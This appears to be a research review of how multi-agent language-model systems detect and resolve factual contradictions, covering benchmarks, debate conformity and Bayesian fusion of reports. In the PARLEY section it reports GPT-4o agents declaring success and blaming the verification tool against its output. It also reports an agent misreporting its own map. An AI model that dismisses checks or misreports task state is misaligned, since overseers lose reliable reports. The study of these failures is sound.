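An agent can also discover a contradiction by searching notes that all the agents share. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, planted contradictions in software documentation and asked agents to find them. According to one page about Docker, a tool for packaging software, an installer had shrunk from 960 MB to 400 MB, but another page gave 720 MB. One agent noted the first page's figure at step 2. More than 200 steps later, a second agent read the other page, searched the notes for that page's wording, found the old entry and reported the contradiction.

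With Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet, one agent found 10.6% of the planted contradictions and eight agents found 57.5%. Much of such a gain can come from having more readers. Four copies of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, found 10.0% with shared notes, 6.6% when each could read only its own notes, and 8.1% with no notes. The scoring was also generous because it did not penalize false alarms. Unlike the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study, these were explicitly assigned to look for contradictions.

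### Contradictions among three or more claims

Comparing reports two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose one robot reports that the red box is north of the blue one, a second that the blue box is north of the green one, and a third that the green box is north of the red one. Any two of these reports can be true together, but all three cannot.

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested this with agents that matched terms across several technical vocabularies. A chain of plausible matches can lead back to the first vocabulary and equate two of its terms that mean different things, such as "author" and "author of paper". Each of the 40 tasks contained such a conflict. A single agent that saw all the proposed matches and knew the rules they had to obey left no conflicts. When a separate call to the same model handled each pair of vocabularies, conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 merged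 results. Checking the vocabularies pair by pair missed all nine, which a check of the whole network caught.

Detecting a conflict did not show which match was wrong, so each agent along a faulty chain deleted its own match. The group deleted 47 matches to remove nine conflicts, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

### Facts that nobody mentions

In an open discussion, agents may never mention the facts that would expose a mistake. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks that test for this problem. The tasks follow a design from social psychology in which the facts everyone knows favor a wrong answer, but combining the facts that each member alone knows points to the right one.

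In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people: up a hill, through a tunnel to a town, or over a bridge to a city. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails up the hill. Only one knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do. The right choice is the hill, which also has a driveway.

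Across 15 models, groups answered 30.1% of the tasks correctly after discussion, while single agents with all the facts answered 80.7% correctly. Li and colleagues tested whether the groups failed to share facts or failed to combine them by making every agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 from 3.7% to 92.6% and that of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3% to 98.2%, which shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them.

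Requiring agents to share information works better than asking them to. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 36.7% when their instructions said that members held different information, and 46.7% when the instructions told them to share everything. In a procedure that required sharing, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarized the evidence and voted. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 groups reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups reached 72.7%. Discussion helped larger groups less, adding 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one point with seven, though each group size had different tasks and the largest groups had only five tasks.

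Gains on HiddenBench should be interpreted with caution because the facts that only one agent holds are nearly always the useful ones, so a system can do well simply by favoring whatever few agents mention. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose correctly 91% of the time when given only the facts that only one agent held, and 6% of the time when given only the facts that every agent held. When they varied who held the helpful and the misleading facts, notes that kept the rarest facts did no better on average than notes that kept facts at random. This caution does not apply to the result on full disclosure, where the agents shared common and rare facts alike.

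### Asking instead of waiting

An agent that doesn't know what its partner needs must either send everything or guess what to send. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested how much asking helps when one agent holds a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and the other knows which entry matters. With messages limited to 64 tokens in total, pairs of Qwen3.5 models answered 100 of 100 cases correctly when the second agent asked first, and 74 correctly when the first agent sent what it could without knowing the question. The advantage disappeared when the researchers encoded the table compactly enough to send in full, so questions are most useful when an agent has too much to send.

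Questions help only if agents ask them. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better than when its partner simply sent entries.

To uncover a mismatch, an agent should ask what its partner observed as well as what it concluded. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and the other knows which one arrived. Each connector is equally likely to be either of two types. Whatever either agent sees, the probability that the connectors match is 50%, so both honestly report 50%. Their reports agree even when the customer has received the wrong part. In a larger test of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

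Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, studied questions between two simulated household robots. The leader knew where everything was and guided a follower that could see only two meters ahead. In one run, the leader said the apple was on the dining table and told the follower to move forward. The follower saw a wall and a sofa but no table, so it asked where the table was in relation to the sofa, and the leader corrected the instruction. In another run, the leader said a mug was just to the follower's left. The follower saw a cabinet there, moved left anyway and hit it. The leader told it to move left again, and it hit the cabinet again. The follower never compared the leader's instruction with its own conflicting observation.

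The follower asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful runs and 0.99 in failed ones, while the leader gave about 25 instructions in both. Baek and colleagues conclude that questions drive success, but the evidence is thin. They describe instruction alone and instruction with questions as separate methods, but they report results from only one setup, in which the follower could ask questions and only 17 of 100 runs succeeded. The follower may have asked more in runs that were going well for other reasons. A single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also wrote both roles with both robots' observations in its context, so the leader and follower were never fully separate.

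*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) makes a more direct comparison by restricting what agents may do. Agents that could only ask for information generally succeeded more often than agents that could only volunteer it. In the strongest setting for Llama 3.1-8B, agents that could do both did best. But some versions of this model succeeded more than 81% of the time without communicating, by relying on memorized patterns of moves, so success in this task is an imperfect measure of communication. In *The Collaboration Tax*, pairs that failed were also less likely than successful pairs to have asked each other for a specific fact.

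### Knowing where to check

An agent asks better questions if it knows which of its conclusions a partner can check. Carver and Lesser (1995), in *The DRESUN Testbed for Research in FA/C Distributed Situation Assessment*, built this knowledge into agents that track vehicles by sound. (FA/C stands for "functionally accurate, cooperative", an approach in which agents correct one another by exchanging tentative results.) Each agent has its own sensors, and the areas that different agents cover partly overlap.

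When an agent infers a track that runs into a neighbor's area, it records an open question about whether the track is consistent with what the neighbor has found. It treats the question as a reason to doubt its own result until the two have compared results. The same kind of doubt arises when a track leaves the agent's area, in which case the neighbor should have the continuation, or when the agent suspects that a signal is a false echo of a vehicle in the neighbor's area. The agent can postpone or drop a question that isn't worth the communication needed to resolve it, since Carver and Lesser do not require the agents to agree on everything.

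An agent that hears a vehicle can use the vehicle's position to work out which neighbor might also have heard it. The workers in Zhang and colleagues' study could not tell from a revenue figure who else had read one. A lead could partly make up for this by asking every worker to report all revenue figures, with their sources.

Carver and Lesser work through an example but do not measure how often the method succeeds. Agent A has a vehicle track for times 2 to 11, and agent B has one for times 1 to 10. The tracks cannot both be right as they stand, because they put one vehicle in two places at once or two vehicles in the same place. The agents can discover this by exchanging only the tracks, but they cannot tell which track to believe without more information, since each rests on some good and some poor data.

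Agent A notices that the tracks agree at times 5 and 6 and that its own data are weak before then, so it builds a third track from B's positions for times 1 to 6 and its own for times 5 to 11. To judge this track, it asks B how strong the evidence is for B's six positions, which B can answer without sending its raw data.

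## How language models settle factual disagreements in conversation

When two agents notice that they contradict each other, they have to decide whose claim to act on. In one maze game that Davidson and colleagues recorded, grok-3-mini proposed a legal move from (1,2) to (2,2), but gemini-2.5-flash wrongly objected and suggested going back to reconsider the route. grok-3-mini went over the map information again and asked whether its partner now agreed. gemini-2.5-flash admitted its mistake, and the pair moved on.

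An agent that meets a contradiction can respond in several ways:

- *Restate* the observation in enough detail for the partner to compare it with its own map, as grok-3-mini did.
- *Ask* what the partner sees, and where. In the row-and-column mix-up between two copies of grok-3, one question about how each agent counted cells could have exposed the problem.
- *Recompute*, by reading the map again or redoing the disputed step. When one copy of gemini-2.5-flash proposed a route that jumped over a cell, the other copy pointed out the illegal step.
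- *Defer* to the partner. When gemini-2.5-flash misread (3,2) and tried to correct gpt-4.1, gpt-4.1 went along with it, though it advised caution.
- *Insist* on the original claim without adding anything to it.

The first three can bring new evidence into the conversation, while deferring and insisting only determine which claim the agents accept. In the split maze, an agent whose map hides the disputed cell should normally defer to its partner, once it is clear that both mean the same cell. If its map shows the cell, it should read the map again and then insist.

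Davidson and colleagues single out grok-3-mini as a good partner because it challenged wrong moves instead of deferring to weaker models. Grok-3-mini and gemini-2.5-flash together scored 0.88 when grok-3-mini opened the conversation and 0.83 when gemini-2.5-flash did, while two copies of gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.76. Grok-3-mini's objections may explain some of the difference, but it was also better at the task in general. An agent can veto a move into a wall only if it knows about the wall, and its map hides about half of the maze. Too much checking can also slow a pair down. Copies of claude-sonnet-4 sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the previous move instead of proposing the next one.

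### Which pairs disagree

To find out which pairs argue most, Davidson and colleagues had two language models label 2,628 conversations from the 53 pairings in their grounding analysis. About half contained a disagreement. The researchers report the differences between pairs as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

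Pairs of identical models had 0.60 times the odds of any disagreement that pairs of different models had (their odds ratio), after controlling for the strength and maker of each model. For example, if a pair of different models disagreed in 60% of games, its odds would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A comparable pair of identical models would have odds of 1.5 × 0.60 = 0.9, so it would disagree in 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%, of games. That is about a fifth fewer games.

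The table gives some of the other ratios. The last two columns cover only the 1,472 conversations in which the agents disagreed. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Any disagreement | Factual | Non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical models, not different ones | 0.60* | 0.66* | 0.97 |
| A weak model opens, not a medium one | 0.69 | 0.60* | 1.13 |
| A strong model opens, not a medium one | 0.93 | 0.59* | 1.44 |
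| A strong model replies, not a medium one | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.61* |
| A Google model opens, not an Anthropic one | 1.30 | 1.91* | 0.88 |

Factual disputes were most common when a medium-strength model opened the conversation. Davidson and colleagues suggest that strong models cause less confusion because they ground their messages more carefully, whereas weak models are less inclined to object. These explanations have opposite implications for accuracy, but counting disputes isn't enough to distinguish them, because a dispute requires both a mistake and an objection. If an agent gets 10% of its reports wrong and its partner objects to half of the mistakes, 5% of the reports lead to a dispute. The same percentage lead to a dispute if the agent gets 30% wrong and its partner objects to one mistake in six.

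The lower rate among identical models is ambiguous for the same reason. Two copies may interpret each other's messages more accurately, or they may share a flaw that neither detects. Short games could also affect the rate because they leave little time to argue, and the analysis did not control for length.

The two labeling models agreed fairly well on which conversations contained a factual dispute (Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on which contained a non-factual dispute (0.48). They labeled only whether a dispute occurred, not which agent was right or whether the agents settled on the correct claim.

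### Accepting a partner's mistake

*The Collaboration Tax* examines how agents handle each other's claims in a wider range of problems. Its 32 tasks are spatial (such as mazes), relational (such as questions about a family tree), or constraint-based (such as scheduling meetings). Eleven models from seven providers attempted each problem alone with all the information, then as two copies with half the information each. The "tax" is the difference between the two scores.

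On average, the pairs lost 28% of the solo score, and the weakest models lost about half. Every model lost most on spatial tasks and least on constraint tasks, where claude-sonnet-4-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. The researchers attribute 80–86% of the loss to coordination. Combining the two views was a smaller obstacle, since a single agent that received both halves kept 93–99% of its full score.

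They then compared successful and failed conversations and identified four habits that were more common in the successful ones:

1. *Sourced claims*: every claim can be traced to one of the two views. (The study calls this grounding, in a narrower sense than Clark and Brennan's.)
2. *Questions*: at least one agent asks its partner for a specific fact.
3. *Integration*: before the decisive claim, an agent writes out what the two views show together.
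4. *Re-derivation*: the agent that receives an answer works it out again before accepting it.

At least two of these four habits were missing from 67% of the failed conversations, and all four were missing from 22%. But 13% of the failed conversations showed all four, so the habits don't guarantee success. A language model labeled the conversations. Four experts checked 100 conversations, and the model's agreement with their majority verdict ranged from a kappa of 0.51 for re-derivation to 0.73 for integration.

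In one failed game, an agent made false claims about walls, and its partner never challenged them. Two copies of claude-sonnet-4-5 had to plan a route across a seven-by-seven street map. Only agent 2's map showed walls. Before agent 1 had shared any useful information, agent 2 announced a "combined map" in which it had swapped the row and column of its own walls.

| On agent 2's map | (3,1) | (2,4) | (2,5) | (3,6) | (4,6) | (6,0) |
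|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In agent 2's message | (1,3) | (4,2) | (5,2) | (6,3) | (6,4) | (0,6) |

Agent 2 also listed walls at (1,1) and (3,3), which lie on the diagonal and so stay the same when the coordinates are swapped. Agent 1 corrected some coordinates in its reply but did not question the walls, and the false ones influenced the route the pair agreed on.

Agreeing on a convention might not have prevented this error, because the speaker misreported its own map, whereas in the grok-3 mix-up the listener looked up the wrong cell. Agent 1 could have checked the list against its own map, which would have contradicted agent 2 if it showed any of the six cells wrongly listed as walls. Agent 1 could also have asked agent 2 to copy out its map row by row, which requires no coordinates. Because agent 1 accepted the walls, a count of disputes would not include this error.

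In another game, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro skipped the last habit, re-derivation. Agent 2 wrote out a combined map with a wall at (3,4). In the same message, it described (3,4) as open, proposed a route through it and ended the game. Agent 1 could have found the contradiction by checking the route, but it never got a turn to do so.

### Requiring agents to check

If the missing habits cause failures, instructions that require them should help. The researchers added four clauses to the agents' instructions. An agent had to cite either its own view or a numbered turn of the conversation for every value or position it stated, and mark anything else as assumed. It had to ask a specific question in its second message and summarize both views before proposing a final answer. Neither agent could end the task until the other had redone the work, so a bare "I agree" did not count.

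Together, the clauses recovered 38% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 52%. The researchers also removed one clause at a time. The table shows the percentage of the loss recovered, with the margin of the 95% interval.

| Clauses in the instructions | All tasks | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 38.3 ± 14.1 | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 41.4 ± 38.0 | 52.5 ± 32.3 |
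| Without sources | 27.7 ± 15.1 | 37.3 ± 16.2 | −2.4 ± 25.4 | 45.6 ± 35.3 |
| Without questions | 18.4 ± 13.4 | 12.1 ± 26.0 | 18.4 ± 21.2 | 28.2 ± 20.5 |
| Without integration | 36.3 ± 13.5 | 30.3 ± 9.9 | 27.5 ± 36.8 | 55.2 ± 22.1 |
| Without re-derivation | 9.9 ± 13.4 | 2.3 ± 12.5 | 2.8 ± 37.5 | 29.4 ± 25.6 |

The clauses seem to have helped most on constraint tasks and least on spatial ones, but the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. For relational tasks, the data are compatible with a recovery anywhere from 3% to 79%.

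The evidence for re-derivation is stronger. Removing the re-derivation clause cut the recovery across all tasks from 38% to 10%. Removing the integration clause made almost no difference, although integration was the strongest single predictor of the size of the loss in the original conversations. The habit that best predicts the loss is therefore not always the one to require. Agents that must redo the work may also combine the two views as they do it, which would make a separate integration instruction redundant.

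With the clauses, conversations averaged 15.9 turns instead of 18.2, so extra turns do not explain the benefit, although the agents wrote about 40% more text in total. In this comparison, which covers 31 of the tasks, the average score rose from 0.402 to 0.439. This gain is about half the 0.079 found in the main analysis, so the size of the benefit is less certain than its direction.

### Agents against a checking tool

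In the maze, the agents learn they were wrong only when they step into a wall, which ends the game. *PARLEY* uses puzzles in which agents receive feedback and can try again. Pairs of GPT-4o agents, using an OpenAI model from 2024, had 100 conversations on each of four tasks, with each conversation limited to 30 turns.

| Task | What the agents see and can do | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tangram Reference | One sees four abstract figures in order. The other has to reproduce the sequence from a description. | 34% |
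| Map Task | One sees a map with obstacles. The other moves across it without seeing it. | 55% |
| Grid Coordination | Both see the same three-by-three grid and the target pattern. One can place only crosses, the other only circles. | 73% |
| Scene Comparison | Each sees a version of a scene with two objects missing. They have to find all four differences. | 80% |

GPT-4o also served as the judge and extracted 1,621 errors from the 400 conversations. The researchers grouped the errors by similarity:

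| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Failing to verify the state of the task | 34.7% |
| Failing to act on feedback | 21.2% |
| Unclear or redundant communication | 17.4% |
| Losing track of what the pair has tried | 15.1% |
| Poor spatial reasoning | 6.0% |
| Misreading the image | 5.6% |

In one Grid Coordination game, a checking tool reported one remaining difference between the grid and the target. Both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed "an error in the verification system". The tool compared the grids directly, while the agents read screenshots, and nearly all the image-reading errors in the study occurred in this task. The agents' agreement was weak evidence of a match, because two copies of one model looking at the same picture can easily make the same mistake. The study counts blaming the tool in its largest group of errors, but that group also includes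 declaring success too early, so its share does not show how often agents blamed the tool.

Verification errors were more common in successful conversations (89%) than in failed ones (70%), perhaps because pairs that checked more often had more chances to make them. Failing to act on feedback distinguished the two groups much better, occurring in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. In one Tangram game, an agent learned that two of its four figures were wrong, tried another sequence, and then submitted the first one again. Failed conversations also last longer and therefore contain more feedback to ignore, which may explain part of the difference in rates.

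People who work together often favor their own perspective, even when they know that a partner has different information. The researchers report that GPT-4o agents sometimes did the opposite and gave up a correct position as soon as their partner disagreed. They base this on excerpts and do not say how often it happened. The maze transcripts suggest that models differ, since gpt-4.1 yielded to its partner while gemini-2.5-flash insisted on a misreading.

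The researchers then gave the agents a set of instructions that addressed all six types of error. For example, agents had to trust a tool's results over their own intuition, take a partner's interpretation seriously, and never submit a failed answer twice. In 200 new conversations, the success rate rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. It rose in every task, by 7 to 13 percentage points, though none of the four increases is statistically significant on its own. Because the agents received all the instructions at once, the study cannot show which ones helped. It also tested only GPT-4o.

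### Conformity or learning

An agent that changes its mind after hearing a partner may have learned something, or it may just have conformed. Research on *multi-agent debate* offers a way to tell these apart. In these debates, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a control that much of this work lacks. They also asked each agent to reconsider without showing it any other answers.

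Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. The researchers then took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5 × 1,040 = 5,200 first answers. Starting from the same first answer, each agent answered again under three separate conditions:

- It reconsidered alone.
- It saw the answers that the other four had chosen.
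- It saw their answers and their reasoning.

When the agents reconsidered without any information from the others, they changed 37% of their answers and kept the remaining 3,277. After seeing only what the others had chosen, they switched to another agent's answer in 960 of these 3,277 cases (29.3%), which Hao and colleagues call *strict conformity*. In another 487 cases, an agent kept its answer both when reconsidering alone and after seeing the others' choices, but adopted another agent's answer once it also saw the reasoning.

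| What the change followed | Changes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning too | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

When agents reconsidered alone, they corrected 275 more answers than they spoiled. Among the answers that did not change at that stage, seeing the other agents' choices led to a net gain of 54 correct answers. Changes that occurred only after the agents read the others' reasoning led to a net loss of 20, so a change of mind after reading an argument was not a sign that the agent had learned something true. This does not prove that the arguments were worthless, because answers that survived the first two conditions were more settled and may more often have been right, which left fewer errors to correct.

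Strict conformity can also improve answers. More than a third of these changes were corrections, and an agent that sees several others choose the same answer has some reason to trust it. The agents also had some ability to tell good answers from bad. Hao and colleagues compared agents that had the same number of others agreeing with them. After seeing the others' answers, agents that were wrong adopted an available correct answer 33% of the time, while agents that were right adopted a wrong one 24% of the time.

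The number of agents that gave an answer mattered greatly. In a separate test, the researchers controlled how many of the four other agents gave the correct answer.

| Correct answers among the other four | Accuracy of the agent that saw them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A single correct agent rarely prevailed over three that were wrong. This is a problem when agents see different parts of the environment, because the one that disagrees may be the only one that can see the disputed cell.

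Debate did not improve the group's decisions more than reconsidering alone did. The majority vote was initially right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions. It was right on 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and on the same share after they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. When the researchers tried to make agents less likely to adopt one another's answers, whether right or wrong, both good and bad changes became rarer, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

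Agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing what the others had chosen, but 55% of these had also changed when the agent reconsidered alone. Without this control, all of the changes might have looked like social influence. The rate of change depends heavily on the model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same questions. It also depends on the wording of the request. On another test, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to reconsider and 8.8% when asked to answer again.

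These results don't transfer directly to perceptual conflicts. In a debate over an exam question, all the agents read the same text, so they can offer each other reasoning but no new observations. In the split maze, a partner's report about a hidden cell may be the only evidence available, and an agent that accepts it learns something even though it cannot check the report. Likewise, full disclosure helped so much on HiddenBench because each agent had facts the others lacked.

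Conformity is a concern when an agent gives up something its own map shows. One copy of grok-3 did this in the row-and-column mix-up when it accepted that (1,2) was a wall, although its map showed the cell as open. A maze version of the experiment could test how common this is. Researchers would ask an agent to reread a cell on its own, then show it a partner's contradictory claim, and finally show it the claim along with the part of the partner's map that supports it. An agent that changes its answer only in the last case has responded to evidence.

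### Acting without settling the dispute

Agents can sometimes complete a task without deciding who is right. *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that wrote short Python programs together, while a fourth managed them and a fifth ran the code. One of the three programmers was given a false belief about something the task required, such as that the function for removing duplicates from a list is called distinct(), when the standard solution uses set().

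The false belief barely affected the results. Teams based on Qwen 2.5 7B passed 71.5% of the tests without it and between 71.0% and 71.7% with it, depending on how Ju and colleagues had planted it. Teams based on Llama 3.1 8B passed 30.7% without it and between 28.9% and 31.2% with it. Ju and colleagues found that teams with a planted conflict more often wrote programs that avoided the disputed function. This stopped working when the researchers planted too many false beliefs, and performance collapsed.

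In the maze, the equivalent is to take a route that avoids the disputed cell. This adds no steps if another route is just as short, but it is impossible when the only way to the goal runs through that cell. The programming teams also had an advantage over a pair of agents, because only one of the three programmers had the false belief.

Ju and colleagues argue that differences in knowledge make teams better. When they replaced two of the three programmers with different models, teams based on Llama improved, as did teams based on InternLM, another small model, while teams based on Qwen declined slightly. But Qwen was the strongest of the three models, so the other teams gained a more capable member as well as different knowledge, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

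Agents can also each act on their own conclusions. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) simulated drones that respond to disasters on a ten-by-ten grid, using reports that are sometimes contradictory or incomplete. In one version, the drones discuss the reports, vote, and all fly to the winning cell. In the other, each drone chooses its own destination after the discussion. Wu and Ito conclude from this and two other simulations that some disagreement makes groups more adaptable when conditions change.

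The drone comparison is weaker evidence about factual disagreement than it may seem. One of its main measures is the share of disaster cells that at least one drone attends, and a team that has to fly to a single cell can attend only one at a time, so even drones that agreed on every fact would do better if they spread out. The result does show why agents should treat agreement about the facts separately from agreement about what to do. In the maze, the two agents can't act differently from each other, because they have to agree on every move.

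### People who see different things

*Not seeing eye to eye* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford experiment that deliberately created perceptual conflicts between people. Fifty-two pairs sat face to face in mixed-reality headsets, which add virtual objects to a view of the real room, and memorized nine virtual objects of different shapes and colors on a table. Each person wrote down what they remembered, then the pair discussed it and agreed on a joint answer.

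In the first round, both people saw the same arrangement. In the second, the headsets showed them different arrangements, with one or two pairs of objects swapped. So they saw different objects in two or four of the nine places, and each could be right about what they had seen.

When more objects differed, people changed more of their individual answers to reach a joint one, partly because at least one person has to give way for every place on which they disagree. They also moved less in synchrony with their partners and found the task more mentally demanding. They were less confident in the joint answer and less willing to submit it.

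Participants' confidence in their own and their partner's memory did not differ measurably between the two conditions, nor did their trust in their partner or the technology. They seem to have doubted the agreement itself without blaming anyone for the conflict. The study compares a smaller conflict with a larger one, so it does not show how either differs from a second round in which both people saw the same thing.

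Han and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Mori and Arai (2010) that more closely resembles a language-model debate. Four people judged the length of lines aloud, and polarizing glasses made one of them see a different line from the other three. Women in the minority more often gave in to the majority, while men did not. As with the agents in the street map game, the participants were sincere, so their manner could not have revealed which report to doubt.

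Doubt about a joint answer gives a pair a reason to check again before acting, but language models do not reliably express it. In *CollabSim*, a model that always voted wrongly was about as confident as one that always voted correctly. The two GPT-4o agents in the grid puzzle declared a perfect match even after a tool's output had shown otherwise.

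## Weighing two conflicting reports

The language models in those conversations often settled a contradiction by insisting, giving in or following the majority. With rules from statistics and robotics, an agent instead weighs each report by its reliability. These rules differ in what the agent must know about the sources, such as how often each one errs and whether they share evidence.

### Conflict or noise

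Two numerical readings almost never match exactly, so the agents first have to decide whether the difference is larger than ordinary error would explain. Suppose two robots measure the distance to the same wall, and each sensor's error has a *variance* (average squared error) of 4, so a typical error is about 2 m. One robot reads 10 m and the other 14 m. Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010), in *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid Problems*, describe a common test, which divides the squared difference by the sum of the variances:

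d² = (z₁ − z₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here d² = 16 / 8 = 2. If the second robot had read 20 m, d² would be 100 / 8 = 12.5. When both robots measure the same distance and their errors are independent and normally distributed, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases. The readings of 10 m and 14 m are therefore compatible. A reading of 20 m would conflict with the 10 m reading, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 2,500 pairs.

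Bochardt and Uhlmann note that no formula can separate a fault from a rare but legitimate error, so the designer has to choose a level that suits the application, and it need not be 95%. *ModTrack* (Iyer, Roberts and Ayanian, 2026) tracks pedestrians with several cameras and uses a 99% level. At that level, and with two coordinates per position, the threshold rises to 9.21. *ModTrack* also discards any pedestrian that only one camera reports, because the cameras' views overlap so much that most such sightings are false. The same policy would discard almost every report in the split maze.

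The test has some weaknesses:

- *Vague readings pass easily.* A reading of 40 m with a variance of 400 is compatible with 10 m (900 / 404 ≈ 2.2), but a reading of 16 m with a variance of 4 is not (36 / 8 = 4.5). *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) warns that trackers which match readings to objects by d² alone therefore favor uncertain ones. Iyer and colleagues add the logarithm of the summed variance when they match readings to tracks. With that term, the scores become 8.2 for the vague reading and 6.6 for the precise one, so the precise one is the better match.
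- *Shared errors hide conflicts.* If both sensors have the same calibration error, it shifts both readings equally and cancels out of the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the difference between the robots' readings has a variance of 4 instead of 8. Then d² for 10 m and 14 m is 4, and the readings conflict after all.
- *Rejecting readings distorts later checks.* As *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) explains, the readings that pass no longer follow the chi-square distribution. At the 95% level, their average d² is about 0.76 instead of 1, so a robot that judges its sensors only by accepted readings will think them better than they are.

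If the readings are compatible and their errors independent, the robots can average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, give the formulas:

z = (z₁σ₂² + z₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

For readings of 10 m and 14 m, the result is 12 m with a variance of 2, half that of either reading. But the conflict test has to come first, because the second formula ignores how far apart the readings are. For 10 m and 20 m, it also gives a variance of 2, even though the average of 15 m is far from both readings.

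When the test fails, Bochardt and Uhlmann recommend *covariance union*, which finds an estimate whose variance is large enough whichever reading is wrong. For readings of 10 m and 20 m, it gives 15 m with a variance of 4 + 5² = 29, where 5 is the distance from the estimate to each reading. With a variance this large, the robots learn little about the wall's position.

### Bayesian fusion

A cell either holds a wall or does not, so there is no difference between two readings to measure. The agents can instead ask how probable a wall is, given both reports. Let W mean that (2,3) is a wall, and let r₁ and r₂ be the reports. Bayes' rule gives

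P(W | r₁, r₂) = P(r₁, r₂ | W) P(W) / P(r₁, r₂)

P(not W | r₁, r₂) = P(r₁, r₂ | not W) P(not W) / P(r₁, r₂)

Dividing one equation by the other removes P(r₁, r₂) and leaves the odds of a wall. If the reports are also *conditionally independent*, the probability of both together is the product of their separate probabilities, so

odds(W | r₁, r₂) = odds(W) × [P(r₁ | W) / P(r₁ | not W)] × [P(r₂ | W) / P(r₂ | not W)]

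Each ratio in brackets is a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the agent would make that report if there were a wall with how often it would if there were none.

Suppose walls fill 30% of cells. Agent 1 says "wall" and is right 90% of the time, whatever the cell holds. Agent 2 says "path" and is right 80% of the time. The odds of a wall are then

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.429 × 9 × 0.25 ≈ 0.964

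which is a probability of 0.964 / 1.964, or about 49%. Agent 1 is more reliable, but walls are uncommon enough to cancel its advantage. With equal prior odds, the answer would have been 69%.

Conditional independence means that once the true content of the cell is known, one agent's report doesn't help predict the other's. The reports can still agree often, since both depend on the cell. The assumption fails if the agents share a source of error, such as a smudged map they both copied.

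To calculate an agent's likelihood ratio, the listener needs to know how often the agent reports a wall when there is one and how often it reports a wall when there is none. The agent's overall accuracy may not be enough. For example, an agent that says "path" about every cell is right 70% of the time in this maze, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so its reports are uninformative.

It also matters whether agents exchange observations or conclusions. After its own observation, agent 1 should give a wall a probability of 79%, and agent 2 should give it 10%. Both figures already include the 30% prior. Multiplying the agents' odds counts the prior twice and gives 29%, so they have to divide by the prior odds once to get back to 49%. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of language-model agents without this correction, which is valid there because it assumes all answers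 are equally likely beforehand.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each report adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stopping rule based on this sum. The agents keep collecting evidence while

log(β / (1 − α)) < Λ < log((1 − β) / α)

where Λ is the sum of the log likelihood ratios, and α and β are the error rates they will tolerate for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a wall. With both set to 5%, the limits are about −2.94 and 2.94. The two reports give Λ = log 9 + log 0.25 ≈ 0.81, so the agents should look again before they decide.

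### Counting one observation twice

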